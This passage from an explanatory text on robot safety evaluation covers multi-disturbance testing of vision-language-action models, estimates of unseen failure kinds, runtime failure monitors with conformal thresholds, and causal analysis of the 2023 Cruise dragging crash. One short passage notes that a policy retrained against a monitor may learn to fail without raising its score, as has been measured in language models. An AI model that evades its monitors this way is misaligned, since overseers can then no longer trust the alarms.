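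Adaptive stress testing comes closer to estimating the probability of failure because it tracks how likely each disturbance is. But the probability of one path to failure is only part of the total. Importance sampling tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in operation, then weights the results to correct for this. It can estimate a failure rate if engineers know exactly how much the testing changed the frequency of each scenario.

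A single failure can still disprove a safety claim. If it occurs inside the verified region, where engineers claim to have proved safety, then at least one assumption behind the proof is false or the region's boundary is wrong.

### Testing disturbances one at a time

Testers often vary one condition at a time, for example dim light on one day and a shifted camera on the next. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, examined whether this misses failures that appear only when conditions combine. They tested six vision-language-action models on simulated manipulation tasks with six disturbances:

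- a change of camera position
- a change of lighting
- a different starting position for the arm
- noise and blur in the image
- errors in how the arm carries out commands
- a reworded instruction

The evaluation used 400 set-ups, ten for each of 40 tasks. Every model attempted each set-up once under each disturbance alone and once under all six together, with the same disturbance values. Each model did this at three levels of severity, for a total of 8,400 runs per model. With another 2,000 undisturbed runs per model, there were 62,400 runs across all models.

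Because the set-ups match, the results show which individual outcomes changed. Sawada and Kasahara use the term emergent failure for a set-up in which the model succeeds under every single disturbance but fails under the combination. In a compensated success, the model fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds under all six. For VLA-JEPA, one of the models, their percentages at the mildest level correspond to these counts:

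| | Succeeded under all six together | Failed under all six together |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded under every single disturbance | 313 | 39 |
| Failed under at least one | 35 | 13 |

The single tests exposed 48 weak set-ups and the combined test exposed 52, but only 13 set-ups appear in both groups. The other 39 combined failures (75%) were emergent, meaning they appeared only in the combined test. One-at-a-time testing would have given roughly the right failure rate but misidentified most of the set-ups that fail, so it is not enough for finding failure modes.

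The same thing happened with other models. At medium severity, 13.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's set-ups were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes, so 27.25% of outcomes changed but the overall success rate differed by only 0.25 percentage points. For UniVLA at the mildest level, 29.0% of outcomes changed with no statistically detectable difference in the overall success rate. VLA-JEPA at medium severity had the largest share of changed outcomes, 34.5%, and the combination also clearly lowered its overall success rate, by 11 percentage points.

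Some of these changes may be due to chance. VLA-JEPA and two other models choose their actions partly at random, so a second attempt at the same set-up can end differently. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the disturbed runs of these three models, and the rates of emergent failure and compensated success changed by less than 3 percentage points. Stable rates don't rule out chance, because the overall rates could also be stable if individual outcomes were random. The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are better evidence, because these models weren't among the three that choose actions partly at random.

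The experiment covers simulated task failures on one type of robot, so it can't show how often combined disturbances injure people. It also can't show which disturbances interact, because Sawada and Kasahara tested only the combination of all six, out of 57 possible combinations of two or more. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each added disturbance, so a hospital with twenty disturbances couldn't test them all.

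### Estimating what has not appeared

Suppose the hospital runs 100,000 trial deliveries with staff watching, which is ten days of work for the whole fleet. Staff intervene 400 times by stopping a robot or steering it away. Afterwards they sort the interventions into kinds by cause, and 20 of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate uses these rare kinds to estimate the chance of meeting a new one:

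**Chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen once ÷ number of events**

Here the estimate is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. We can see why this works by treating any one of the 400 interventions as the latest to arrive. Its kind would be new to the record only if none of the other 399 shared it, which is true of 20 of the 400.

The robots need an intervention about once every 250 deliveries, and one intervention in 20 is of a new kind, so a new kind appears about every 5,000 deliveries. The full fleet would at first encounter two new kinds a day.

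New kinds of intervention occur about 200 times per million deliveries. This isn't an injury rate, because in most of these cases nobody would have been hurt. But if one in 200 would have ended in an injury without staff there to step in, new kinds alone would reach the hospital's limit of one injury per million deliveries.

If 10 kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard formula gives this estimate a 95% range of about 2% to 8%. Chao1, a method ecologists use to count species, gives a rough estimate of how many kinds remain unseen from the same counts. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 20² ÷ (2 × 10), or about 20 unseen kinds. Chao1 tends to give a minimum, so the true number may be much higher.

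### From codebreaking to software testing

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised the estimate during wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tells this history and applies the estimate to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced the use of the estimate for residual risk in software. A tester who fuzzes a program for a week without a crash knows that bugs may remain but not how likely the next input is to reveal one. *STADS* treats each path through the program's code as a species and each input as a captured animal. Its main hypothesis is that almost all the available information about undiscovered species comes from the rare species already found.

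One example is libjpeg-turbo, a widely used software library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last new path was found was nearly useless as an alternative measure because it could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

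The chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug, because any input that reveals a new bug also counts as a new species. The hospital can use the same reasoning only if every injury would also be recorded as an intervention. The limit doesn't cover accidents that nobody notices, such as a robot bumping a patient in an otherwise empty corridor.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects an estimate that goes wrong when one event reveals several new things. In the paper's example, the hundredth run of a program reaches a rarely used branch and adds about a thousand pieces of code seen only once. The estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, which is impossible. The corrected method counts the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3 ÷ 100. In tests on eight real programs, the median error of the corrected estimate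 was a fifth of the original's. If hospital staff attach several labels to one intervention, such as "wet floor" and "blocked sensor", they should likewise count the intervention once.

If no kind has occurred exactly once in the record, the formula gives zero, as if no new kind could ever appear. In that case, Lee and Böhme set the count of kinds seen exactly once to one, which would give an estimate of 1 in 400 for the hospital's 400 interventions.

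### Koopman's heavy tail

Testing reduces risk mainly by finding failures that engineers then fix. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) used a hypothetical example to show how this can fail. Two driverless cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers test each car for a billion miles.

The first car has 100 possible kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only 1% of them. After the engineers fix every kind they saw, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

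A distribution like the second car's has a heavy tail, which means that very rare events together make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an introduction to Koopman's paper on the subject, concludes that simply driving until something fails, fixing it and repeating might then never make a car acceptably safe.

The Good-Turing estimate would be very different for these two cars. Each meets about 1,000 surprises in its billion miles. Almost none of the first car's kinds of surprise would occur only once, so its estimate would be close to zero. About 990 of the second car's kinds would occur only once, which gives an estimate of about 99%. The hospital's 5% is much closer to the first car's estimate, at least for events common enough to need 400 interventions in ten days.

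Koopman's figures are illustrative, and the slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a more recent essay by Koopman, gives reasons to expect a heavy tail on public roads. New situations often combine familiar things in a new way. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed post and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The world also keeps changing, and training a car on a failure may not fix it. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's driverless cars learn to stop for school buses.

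Hospital corridors are less varied than roads, and the hospital can avoid some rare situations by keeping robots out of its busiest areas. A single response can also keep many different surprises from causing failures. A robot that stops for anything solid in its path doesn't have to recognise a dropped crutch or a loose therapy dog. This works only when the robot can sense the surprise and stopping is safe.

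### When the estimate fails

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next events come from the same conditions as the earlier ones. An estimate from a July trial therefore can't account for new kinds of failure caused by crowded corridors in winter, by a software update, or by a move to another hospital.

The search method can also change the conditions. Greybox fuzzing, a common form of software testing, keeps inputs that reach new code and builds the next ones from them. Böhme's first experiments in 2018 suggested that the estimate still worked well under this method. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that standard estimates substantially understate the risk, because each discovery makes further discoveries more likely. A tester who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early. The hospital should expect similar underestimates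 if it applies the formula to failures found by a search program like FATE-VLA, which also chooses each test based on earlier results.

Sorting events into kinds is partly arbitrary. Suppose staff record "child in doorway", "wheelchair in doorway" and "visitor in doorway" as separate kinds, each seen once. Merging them into "person in doorway" reduces the number of kinds seen once from 20 to 17 and lowers the estimate from 5% to 4.25%. If staff described every intervention in enough detail, all 400 would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. The hospital should set its sorting rule before the trial. One sensible rule is to count two interventions as the same kind if the same repair would have prevented both.

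Repeated events can also distort the percentage. If a broken lift door caused 300 extra interventions in one afternoon, the chance that the next intervention is of a new kind would fall from 5% to 2.9%, even though the robots were no safer. The rate per delivery is the better figure to report because it would stay at one new kind per 5,000 deliveries.

Some kinds of failure may be too rare to appear in the counts. Suppose the robots have ten unknown failure modes, each of which injures someone once in five million deliveries. Together they cause two injuries per million deliveries, twice the target. A trial of 100,000 deliveries would have about a four in five chance of showing none of them, in which case none would be among the 20 kinds seen once. The full fleet would cause the first of these injuries after about 50 days on average.

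## Detecting failures while the system is running

Engineers can't repair a failure mode that nobody has found, but the robot may still be able to stop before it injures someone. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the system as it runs. When it predicts or detects a failure, it raises an alarm that triggers a fallback, such as stopping or calling a person. The monitor doesn't need a list of everything that can go wrong, as long as different failures produce similar signs.

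In most recent experiments, a learned model called the policy chooses a robot arm's movements. The results don't apply directly to a delivery robot, but the hospital could build and calibrate a monitor in the same way.

### What a monitor reads

Many monitors check whether the robot's situation looks familiar. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained such monitors on camera images and robot states from successful runs. In their most consistent version, a neural network turns familiar observations into something close to standard random noise. An unfamiliar observation lands far from the centre of that noise, and its squared distance from the centre is the score for how unfamiliar it is.

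Other monitors use the policy's internal features, which are the numbers it computes between receiving an image and issuing a motor command. *SAFE* (2025) reports that in some simulated tests these features moved into the same region whenever the policy was failing, even on different tasks. Its monitor is a small network that computes a failure score from these features at each moment. Each training run needs a label for success or failure, but not the time the failure began.

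A monitor can also sample several actions for the same image and measure how much they differ. A wide spread may be harmless, for example when half of the samples steer left around a trolley and half steer right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses entropy, which stays low when the samples form a few tight groups and rises when they scatter. The paper's monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the actions scatter and the observations look unfamiliar over a short period.

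Some policies pick each motor command from a fixed list of options and assign every option a probability, as a language model does with the next word. A low probability for the chosen option might then warn of failure. Many newer policies generate continuous movements by a method called flow matching, which doesn't provide such probabilities. For these policies, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal features to estimate how often a situation occurred in successful runs.

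The detector uses random numbers to estimate how often a situation appeared in the training runs. During training, each moment of each successful run gets a random string of +1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict the string from the features. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its string. If it occurs *n* times with different strings, the best prediction is their average, whose squared entries average about 1/*n*. The score is the mean of the squared entries in the network's prediction, so it is about 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen a hundred times. The network also takes the time step into account, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after it.

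### Setting the threshold

The monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Conformal calibration sets that threshold from runs that went well, so that false alarms occur in no more than a chosen share of such runs. Suppose the hospital accepts false alarms in 10% of harmless deliveries:

1. Staff observe 19 harmless deliveries that played no part in training the monitor.
2. They note the highest score in each delivery.
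3. They sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest. Suppose the last four are 0.52, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.74.
4. They calculate (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18, rounding up if the result isn't a whole number. The 18th score, 0.61, becomes the threshold.

If the next harmless delivery resembles these 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.61 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 10% chance (2 in 20).

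*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to errors in predicting a simulated car's motion. With 500 errors and a 10% target, the threshold is the 451st smallest error, because 501 × 0.9 is 450.9, which rounds up to 451. Lower targets need more data. A target of one false alarm per 1,000 deliveries requires at least 999 calibration deliveries. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of deliveries, so the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm never sounds.

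Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so a single threshold may be too strict at one moment and too loose at another. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, they set it to the average score of successful runs plus a margin, which is chosen so that the desired share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. *SAFE* and FIPER use the same approach.

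### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 deliveries that staff might have observed. For nine in ten of those sets, the true rate would lie between about 2% and 23%. With 500 deliveries in each set, that range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would also have a 10% false-alarm rate after calibration, but it would catch only 10% of failures.

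The guarantee also doesn't give the chance that an alarm is correct. *SAFE* describes an alarm at a 10% target as declaring a failure with a "nominal confidence" of 90%, which is easy to misread as a 90% chance that the alarm is correct. Suppose the hospital's model proposes a dangerous motion in one delivery out of 1,000, as before, and the monitor catches 80% of these. On an average day, the monitor would raise 8 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

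The monitored runs must also resemble the calibration runs. When *SAFE* calibrated its monitor on some tasks and tested it on others, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five test sets. Xu and colleagues had a robot fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, and clean up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. Most of their monitors performed worse in these tests when they used thresholds from normal conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating for each new condition helped, but it requires successful runs in that condition.

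A guarantee may also cover less than a whole run. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee applies to a single 0.1-second step, and their simulated drives last up to 500 steps. If the prediction error exceeded its limit in 10% of steps, it would do so about 50 times in a 500-step drive. The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to the fallback, hard braking.

### How well monitors detect failures

Researchers often report a monitor's AUC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50%. *SAFE* tested a monitor on a Franka robot arm doing 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The AUC was 86.8% on the ten tasks that the monitor had trained on and 64.2% on the other three. Scores based on the policy's action probabilities had an AUC of 46% to 54% on the new tasks.

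In one of the simulators that *SAFE* used, successful runs end early while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a monitor that only measured elapsed time would have separated them perfectly. *SAFE* avoided this problem by comparing all runs of a task over the same length of time.

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrained a policy so that its action probabilities would be higher in successful runs than in failed ones. On 100 simulated test set-ups, AUC rose from 45% to 74%, but the policy's own success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple linear monitor that used the original policy's features reached an AUC of 64%, and the difference between 74% and 64% was not statistically clear. The linear monitor would suit the hospital better, because changing the policy would mean repeating its safety tests.

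Xu and colleagues tested several failure monitors on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They used 2,000 runs for the simulated tasks and 50 for the real ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best monitor in each setting scored about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since a user wouldn't know in advance which monitor would do best.

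A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean catching 76% of failures with false alarms in 24% of successful runs, or catching 52% of failures with no false alarms. These would affect the hospital very differently. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, recommends reporting missed failures and false alarms separately, with the number of runs used to measure each.

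In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the *SAFE* monitor more reliable in new conditions by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. For each of two policies on a real Franka arm, they trained and calibrated the monitor on 148 runs. They report F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over nine alarm settings, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 for the other.

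For the second policy, raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. The improved monitor scored lower than that at every setting. Rajaprakash and colleagues also note that the extra data doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

### Learning from failures or from successes

Training a monitor on failures requires examples of failures, which are dangerous to produce on a real robot and never cover every way to fail. Monitors trained only on successes don't need these examples, but they tend to treat anything new as a failure, as happened with the green towel.

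FIPER is one way to reduce false alarms, because it raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are inconsistent. Römer and colleagues found that it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods across five simulated and real environments. However, if the hospital robot mistakes a person for open floor and consistently steers towards them, FIPER doesn't raise an alarm.

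Huang and colleagues learn the score from successes, then use a small set of labelled successes and failures to convert it into a probability that the run will succeed. In simulation, handing control to an expert when this probability was low raised the success rate compared with no intervention. The hospital could learn the score from ordinary deliveries and, without waiting for injuries, convert it using the 400 interventions from its trial, along with staged collisions with dummies.

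### Warning time

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback has time to work. The hospital robot stops in half a second on a dry floor, but it needs two seconds and a metre on a wet one. If the fallback is a call to an operator who takes ten seconds to respond, the robot has to stop first and wait.

The monitor's computing time shortens the warning time. Xu and colleagues timed an older method that samples 256 actions at every step, and each step took 1.45 seconds. The hospital robot would travel almost a metre and a half in that time. Their own monitor took about 0.04 seconds, in which the robot would travel 4 centimetres. The *SAFE* monitor adds less than a thousandth of a second, because the policy has already computed the features it uses.

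*SAFE* also compared the time of each alarm with the moment when a person watching the video thought the robot had failed or needed help. In one set of simulated tests, the monitor flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. On the real robot, some alarms came after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that comes after the robot drops an object can still save the task, but one that comes after the robot hits a patient cannot prevent the harm.

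*SAFE* computes AUC from the highest score over the whole run, so a late alarm counts as much as an early one. The hospital would need to measure the share of failures that the monitor catches at least half a second before contact, or two seconds on a wet floor.

### Task failure and harm

Most of these experiments count a run as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task. A monitor that uses this definition would raise an alarm for a robot stuck outside a broken lift, but it might not raise one for a robot that brushes past a patient and delivers the medicine on time.

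A monitor trained on successful runs can even learn to treat dangerous behaviour, such as hard contacts and tilted loads, as normal. Fan and colleagues found in simulation that successful runs often break safety rules. Wan and colleagues report that policies that complete more tasks are not safer, a result consistent across the benchmarks that check safety separately from success. The hospital should therefore remove any delivery with a contact or a near miss from the training and calibration data, even if the delivery arrived.

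Zhou and colleagues measured safety directly, though for a filter that corrects commands instead of raising alarms. In their simulation, a car under cruise control follows another car, and a drive is safe only if the gap never falls below 3 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.5 seconds. Adding a conformal margin to an otherwise identical filter raised the share of safe drives, out of 2,400, from 83.0% to 87.6%. A version that also updated its margin during the drive reached 94.3%. A filter that had no conformal margin but allowed for eight possible versions of the car and road reached 99.0%. The car never crashed with any of these filters, so every unsafe drive was a case of following too closely.

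### Limits that monitors share

A score based on the policy's own signals indicates only whether a situation is familiar to the policy, so a monitor that uses it can miss a failure that looks familiar. Wan and colleagues call this the central limitation of such monitors. For example, a corridor behind a glass door may look like any other corridor until the robot hits the glass.

Using the monitor can also spoil its calibration. Suppose the hospital recalibrates every month but keeps only deliveries that raised no alarm, because the others ended early. The highest scores would be missing, so the new threshold would be too low. After one such round, a 10% target would produce false alarms in about 19% of harmless deliveries, and the rate would rise with each further round.

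A policy retrained to avoid alarms may learn to avoid failures, but it may also learn to fail without raising the monitor's score. Researchers have measured this effect in language models, but Wan and colleagues know of no equivalent measurement for robots. The hospital should keep at least one monitor out of training and use it to check the retrained policy.

### How much risk remains

If a monitor catches a share *d* of failures in time, and the fallback prevents harm in a share *b* of those cases, the failure rate becomes:

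**Remaining rate = original rate × (1 − d × b)**

Take the hospital's earlier rate of 51 injuries per million deliveries, and suppose that a monitor catches 80% of these failures in time and the fallback works in 95% of those cases. Then 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%, of the risk remains:

**51 × 0.24 ≈ 12 injuries per million deliveries**

The yearly total falls from 186 injuries to about 45, which is still twelve times the target. To reach the target, the monitor and fallback together would have to prevent more than 98% of the 186 injuries.

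A small test can't establish the 80% detection rate precisely. If the monitor caught 20 of 25 staged failures, the 95% range for its true detection rate would be 59% to 93%, so the remaining injury rate could be from about 6 to 22 per million.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches 80% of the failures that get past the other safeguards. Of the 51 injuries, 50 come from a common cause that also blinds the collision filter, such as a shifted camera. If the monitor reads the same camera, it may miss most of these, even if it catches 80% of all other failures:

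| Common-cause failures caught in time | Injuries per million deliveries | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | about 45 |
| 40% | 31 | about 114 |
| None | 50 | about 183 |

In the last row, the monitor prevents only about three injuries a year. A shared camera doesn't always make the monitor this ineffective, because the monitor may detect that the image has changed. Xu and colleagues moved a simulated camera up by 10 centimetres mid-run, and thresholds from normal conditions still worked well. A smaller shift, or a person hidden by glare, might leave the image looking ordinary. The hospital can find out how well the monitor works only by testing it on the failures that the collision filter misses.

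### The cost of false alarms

Stopping can itself injure people, so false alarms add to the risk:

**Added rate = share of deliveries with a false alarm × chance that a stop injures someone**

If one stop in 10,000 injures a person, as before, false alarms in 10% of deliveries would cause ten injuries per million deliveries. The total would rise from 12 to 22. If the monitor also missed every common-cause failure, the total would be about 60, higher than the 51 without a monitor.

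False alarms also take up staff time. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the fleet would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each took three minutes to check, staff would spend 50 hours a day on them, and they might start clearing alarms without checking them. At 1%, they would spend five hours a day, and the stops would add only one injury per million deliveries.

Lowering the threshold so that false alarms rise from 1% to 10% of deliveries would add nine injuries per million. To break even, the monitor would have to catch another 19% of all failures in time. A gentler fallback would improve this trade-off. For example, the robot could slow down when the score is moderately high and stop only when it is very high.

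## Tracing a failure to its cause

With a monitor that catches 80% of failures in time, the hospital fleet would still injure about 12 people per million deliveries. Nearly all of these injuries happen because a knocked camera gives wrong data to both the model and the collision filter. At first, the hospital knows only that a robot drove into a patient's leg, and it has to work backwards to find the cause.

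### From the accident to a tested cause

Investigators can take five steps:

1. They copy the logs before anyone restarts or updates the robot. The logs should include images, laser scans, motor commands, the filter's decisions, and the versions of the software and map.
2. They put all the logs on one clock and rebuild the timeline. If one clock is 0.2 seconds out, it misplaces the robot by 20 centimetres, most of its stopping distance.
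3. They look for the first departure from safe behaviour. Here, the filter should have started braking at a gap of 1.05 metres and didn't.
4. They replay the event in simulation with one thing changed. Suppose the robot stops in time if they straighten the camera image, but still hits the patient if they only replace the worn tyres.
5. They test the suspected cause on fresh cases. For example, they turn the cameras of other robots by a few degrees and see whether those robots drive into dummies.

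*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2025 evaluation of robot arms, relies on the third step, checking event logs, gripper contacts and camera views for the first divergence from an ideal run. The first divergence is a good place to start, but the cause may be earlier. The hospital robot's first visible mistake is that it didn't brake, but a trolley may have knocked its camera hours before.

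### Why replay is necessary

If the camera was crooked in nine out of ten collisions but also in nine out of ten harmless deliveries, there is little evidence that the crooked camera caused the collisions. Even if crooked cameras were more common in collisions, busy corridors could explain the difference, since they contain more trolleys that can knock cameras and more people the robot can hit.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who only reads a software agent's finished record can't distinguish a cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it. It proposes restoring the agent to an earlier state and running it again with a history that differs only in the suspected cause.

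*ReplayRCA* (2026), also about software agents, describes a procedure that first repeats every recorded action and checks that every observation matches the original. It then replaces one action, lets the agent continue five times, and compares the results with five continuations from the original action. If the hospital robot stopped safely in five of five runs with the camera straightened and in one of five without that change, the difference would be 80 percentage points. The comparison needs the unchanged runs because a model that chooses partly at random might avoid the collision anyway. With only five runs of each kind, one chance outcome changes the difference by 20 points.

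Nobody can restore a real corridor to an earlier state, so a robot's replay usually runs in simulation. A recorded patient will walk the same path whatever the robot does, though a real patient might have stepped aside. A replay generated by a learned model may also show the robot succeeding where a real robot would have failed, as Wan and colleagues warn. The hospital should therefore stage the most important replays with a real robot and a dummy.

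Some investigators have only a recording of the failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for autonomous heavy vehicles that ranks possible causes without reconstructing the event. This saves work but leaves the causes untested. The paper also cites a study of 221 robot software bugs, in which failures often involved several components even when the fix changed only one file.

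### Trigger, weakness and missing safeguard

In the hospital, the trigger is the trolley knocking the camera. The weakness is that the model uses the shifted image as if it were accurate. The safeguard that should have prevented the injury, the collision filter, failed because it used the same camera.

Each of these needs a different repair. A stronger mount would make the trigger rarer, and a check on the camera's alignment would address the weakness. Giving the filter its own laser scanner would help most, because it would also protect people when glare or a dirty lens causes the model to make errors.

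Investigators who stop at the first warning in the log may repair the wrong thing. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) points out that two different faults can trigger the same reliability test. If a dirty lens and a misaligned camera raise the same alarm, staff might clean the lens and return the robot to service with the camera still misaligned.

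### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco until one of them ran over and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other, a partly redacted technical analysis, by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and disputed some of their conclusions.

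At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian then walked against the signal into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking, and its driver later fled.

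The impact threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi's software had tracked both her and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them, and afterwards it tracked her only intermittently. She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the taxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software detected an obstacle and commanded braking 0.25 seconds before impact. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

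The taxi's collision detector then located the impact using the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. Most of her body was hidden from the laser sensors, which picked up only a raised leg, so the detector registered a side impact. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place.

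The taxi was at rest for less than a tenth of a second before it drove off with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Her body held back the wheels, and the resulting mismatch in wheel rotation triggered a stop. Without that stop, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

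Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The steps can be assigned to layers as follows, though the redactions make some of the assignments uncertain:

| Step | Layer |
|---|---|
| The Nissan throws the pedestrian into the taxi's lane | Surroundings |
| The software doesn't foresee the first collision, then loses track of her | Model |
| The taxi brakes for an unidentified object, too late | Model |
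| The collision detector registers a side impact | Physical safeguard that relies on the model's tracking |
| The map has the edge of the lane wrong | Data supplied to the vehicle |
| The taxi pulls over and drags her | Fallback |
| The wheel mismatch stops the taxi | Physical safeguard |
| Remote staff connect after the taxi has moved off | Human oversight |

The dragging was partly a common-cause failure, since poor tracking both delayed the braking and caused errors in the collision detector. The trigger was a person lying low in front of the car, and the weakness was the detector's reliance on tracking. The missing safeguard was one Koopman recommends, a rule that the car stay still after hitting a possible person until remote staff have checked. The software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person when choosing how to respond to a collision.

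Koopman also questions whether the first impact was unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did.

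### How Cruise handled the evidence and the repair

Cruise's staff first worked from a 14-second video that left out the dragging. A full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody was notified until 6:28. Koopman also found no mention in the investigations of a methodical plan for preserving evidence such as communication logs and the vehicle's configuration.

Cruise's report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also omitted the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. An investigator who relied on Cruise's report would have looked only for the cause of the first impact.

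According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), engineers spent about three weeks looking for other cases by reviewing past driving data and running simulations. They estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that a car with the updated version would have stayed still on 2 October.

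The update changed what the taxi does after a collision, so it did not address the late braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed an inquiry into whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. Among 2,759 reports, NHTSA found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. Cruise had stopped operating by then, so nobody could drive the tens of millions of miles needed to check the repair against such a rare event.

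### Several causes, each of them necessary

Exponent concluded that it could not assign the incident a single root cause. The police considered the Nissan's driver "most at fault", and the accident would not have happened without that driver, as Quinn Emanuel wrote. But by Exponent's account, the taxi would probably have stayed still if it had located the impact correctly or had a correct map.

In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) deliberately produced failures of this kind. In their simulation, one robot arm turned a key while the other pushed a door, which opened only if both arms acted together and the push was strong enough. In 119 of 758 attempts, the arms acted at different times and the push was also too weak. When these attempts were replayed, correcting only the timing opened the door in 3, lowering only the required force opened it in none, and making both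 changes opened it in all 119.

How to divide the blame for such a failure among its causes is not a purely factual question. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for software agents, uses Shapley values when steps interact. A cause's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order. If three causes are all necessary, the accident occurs only when the last is added. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the blame.

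The result depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the three causes of the dragging are the Nissan, the wrong impact location and the wrong map. The last two are Cruise's, so Cruise gets two thirds of the blame. If the analyst combines those two into one cause, "Cruise's software", Cruise gets half.

The hospital can choose a repair by comparing how many injuries each one would prevent, without calculating such shares. Without the monitor, the fleet injures 51 people per million deliveries. Removing the common cause would prevent 50 of these injuries, and a model that never proposed a dangerous motion would prevent all 51. The two figures add up to more than 51 because either repair would prevent the same 50 injuries.

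### Automated explanations

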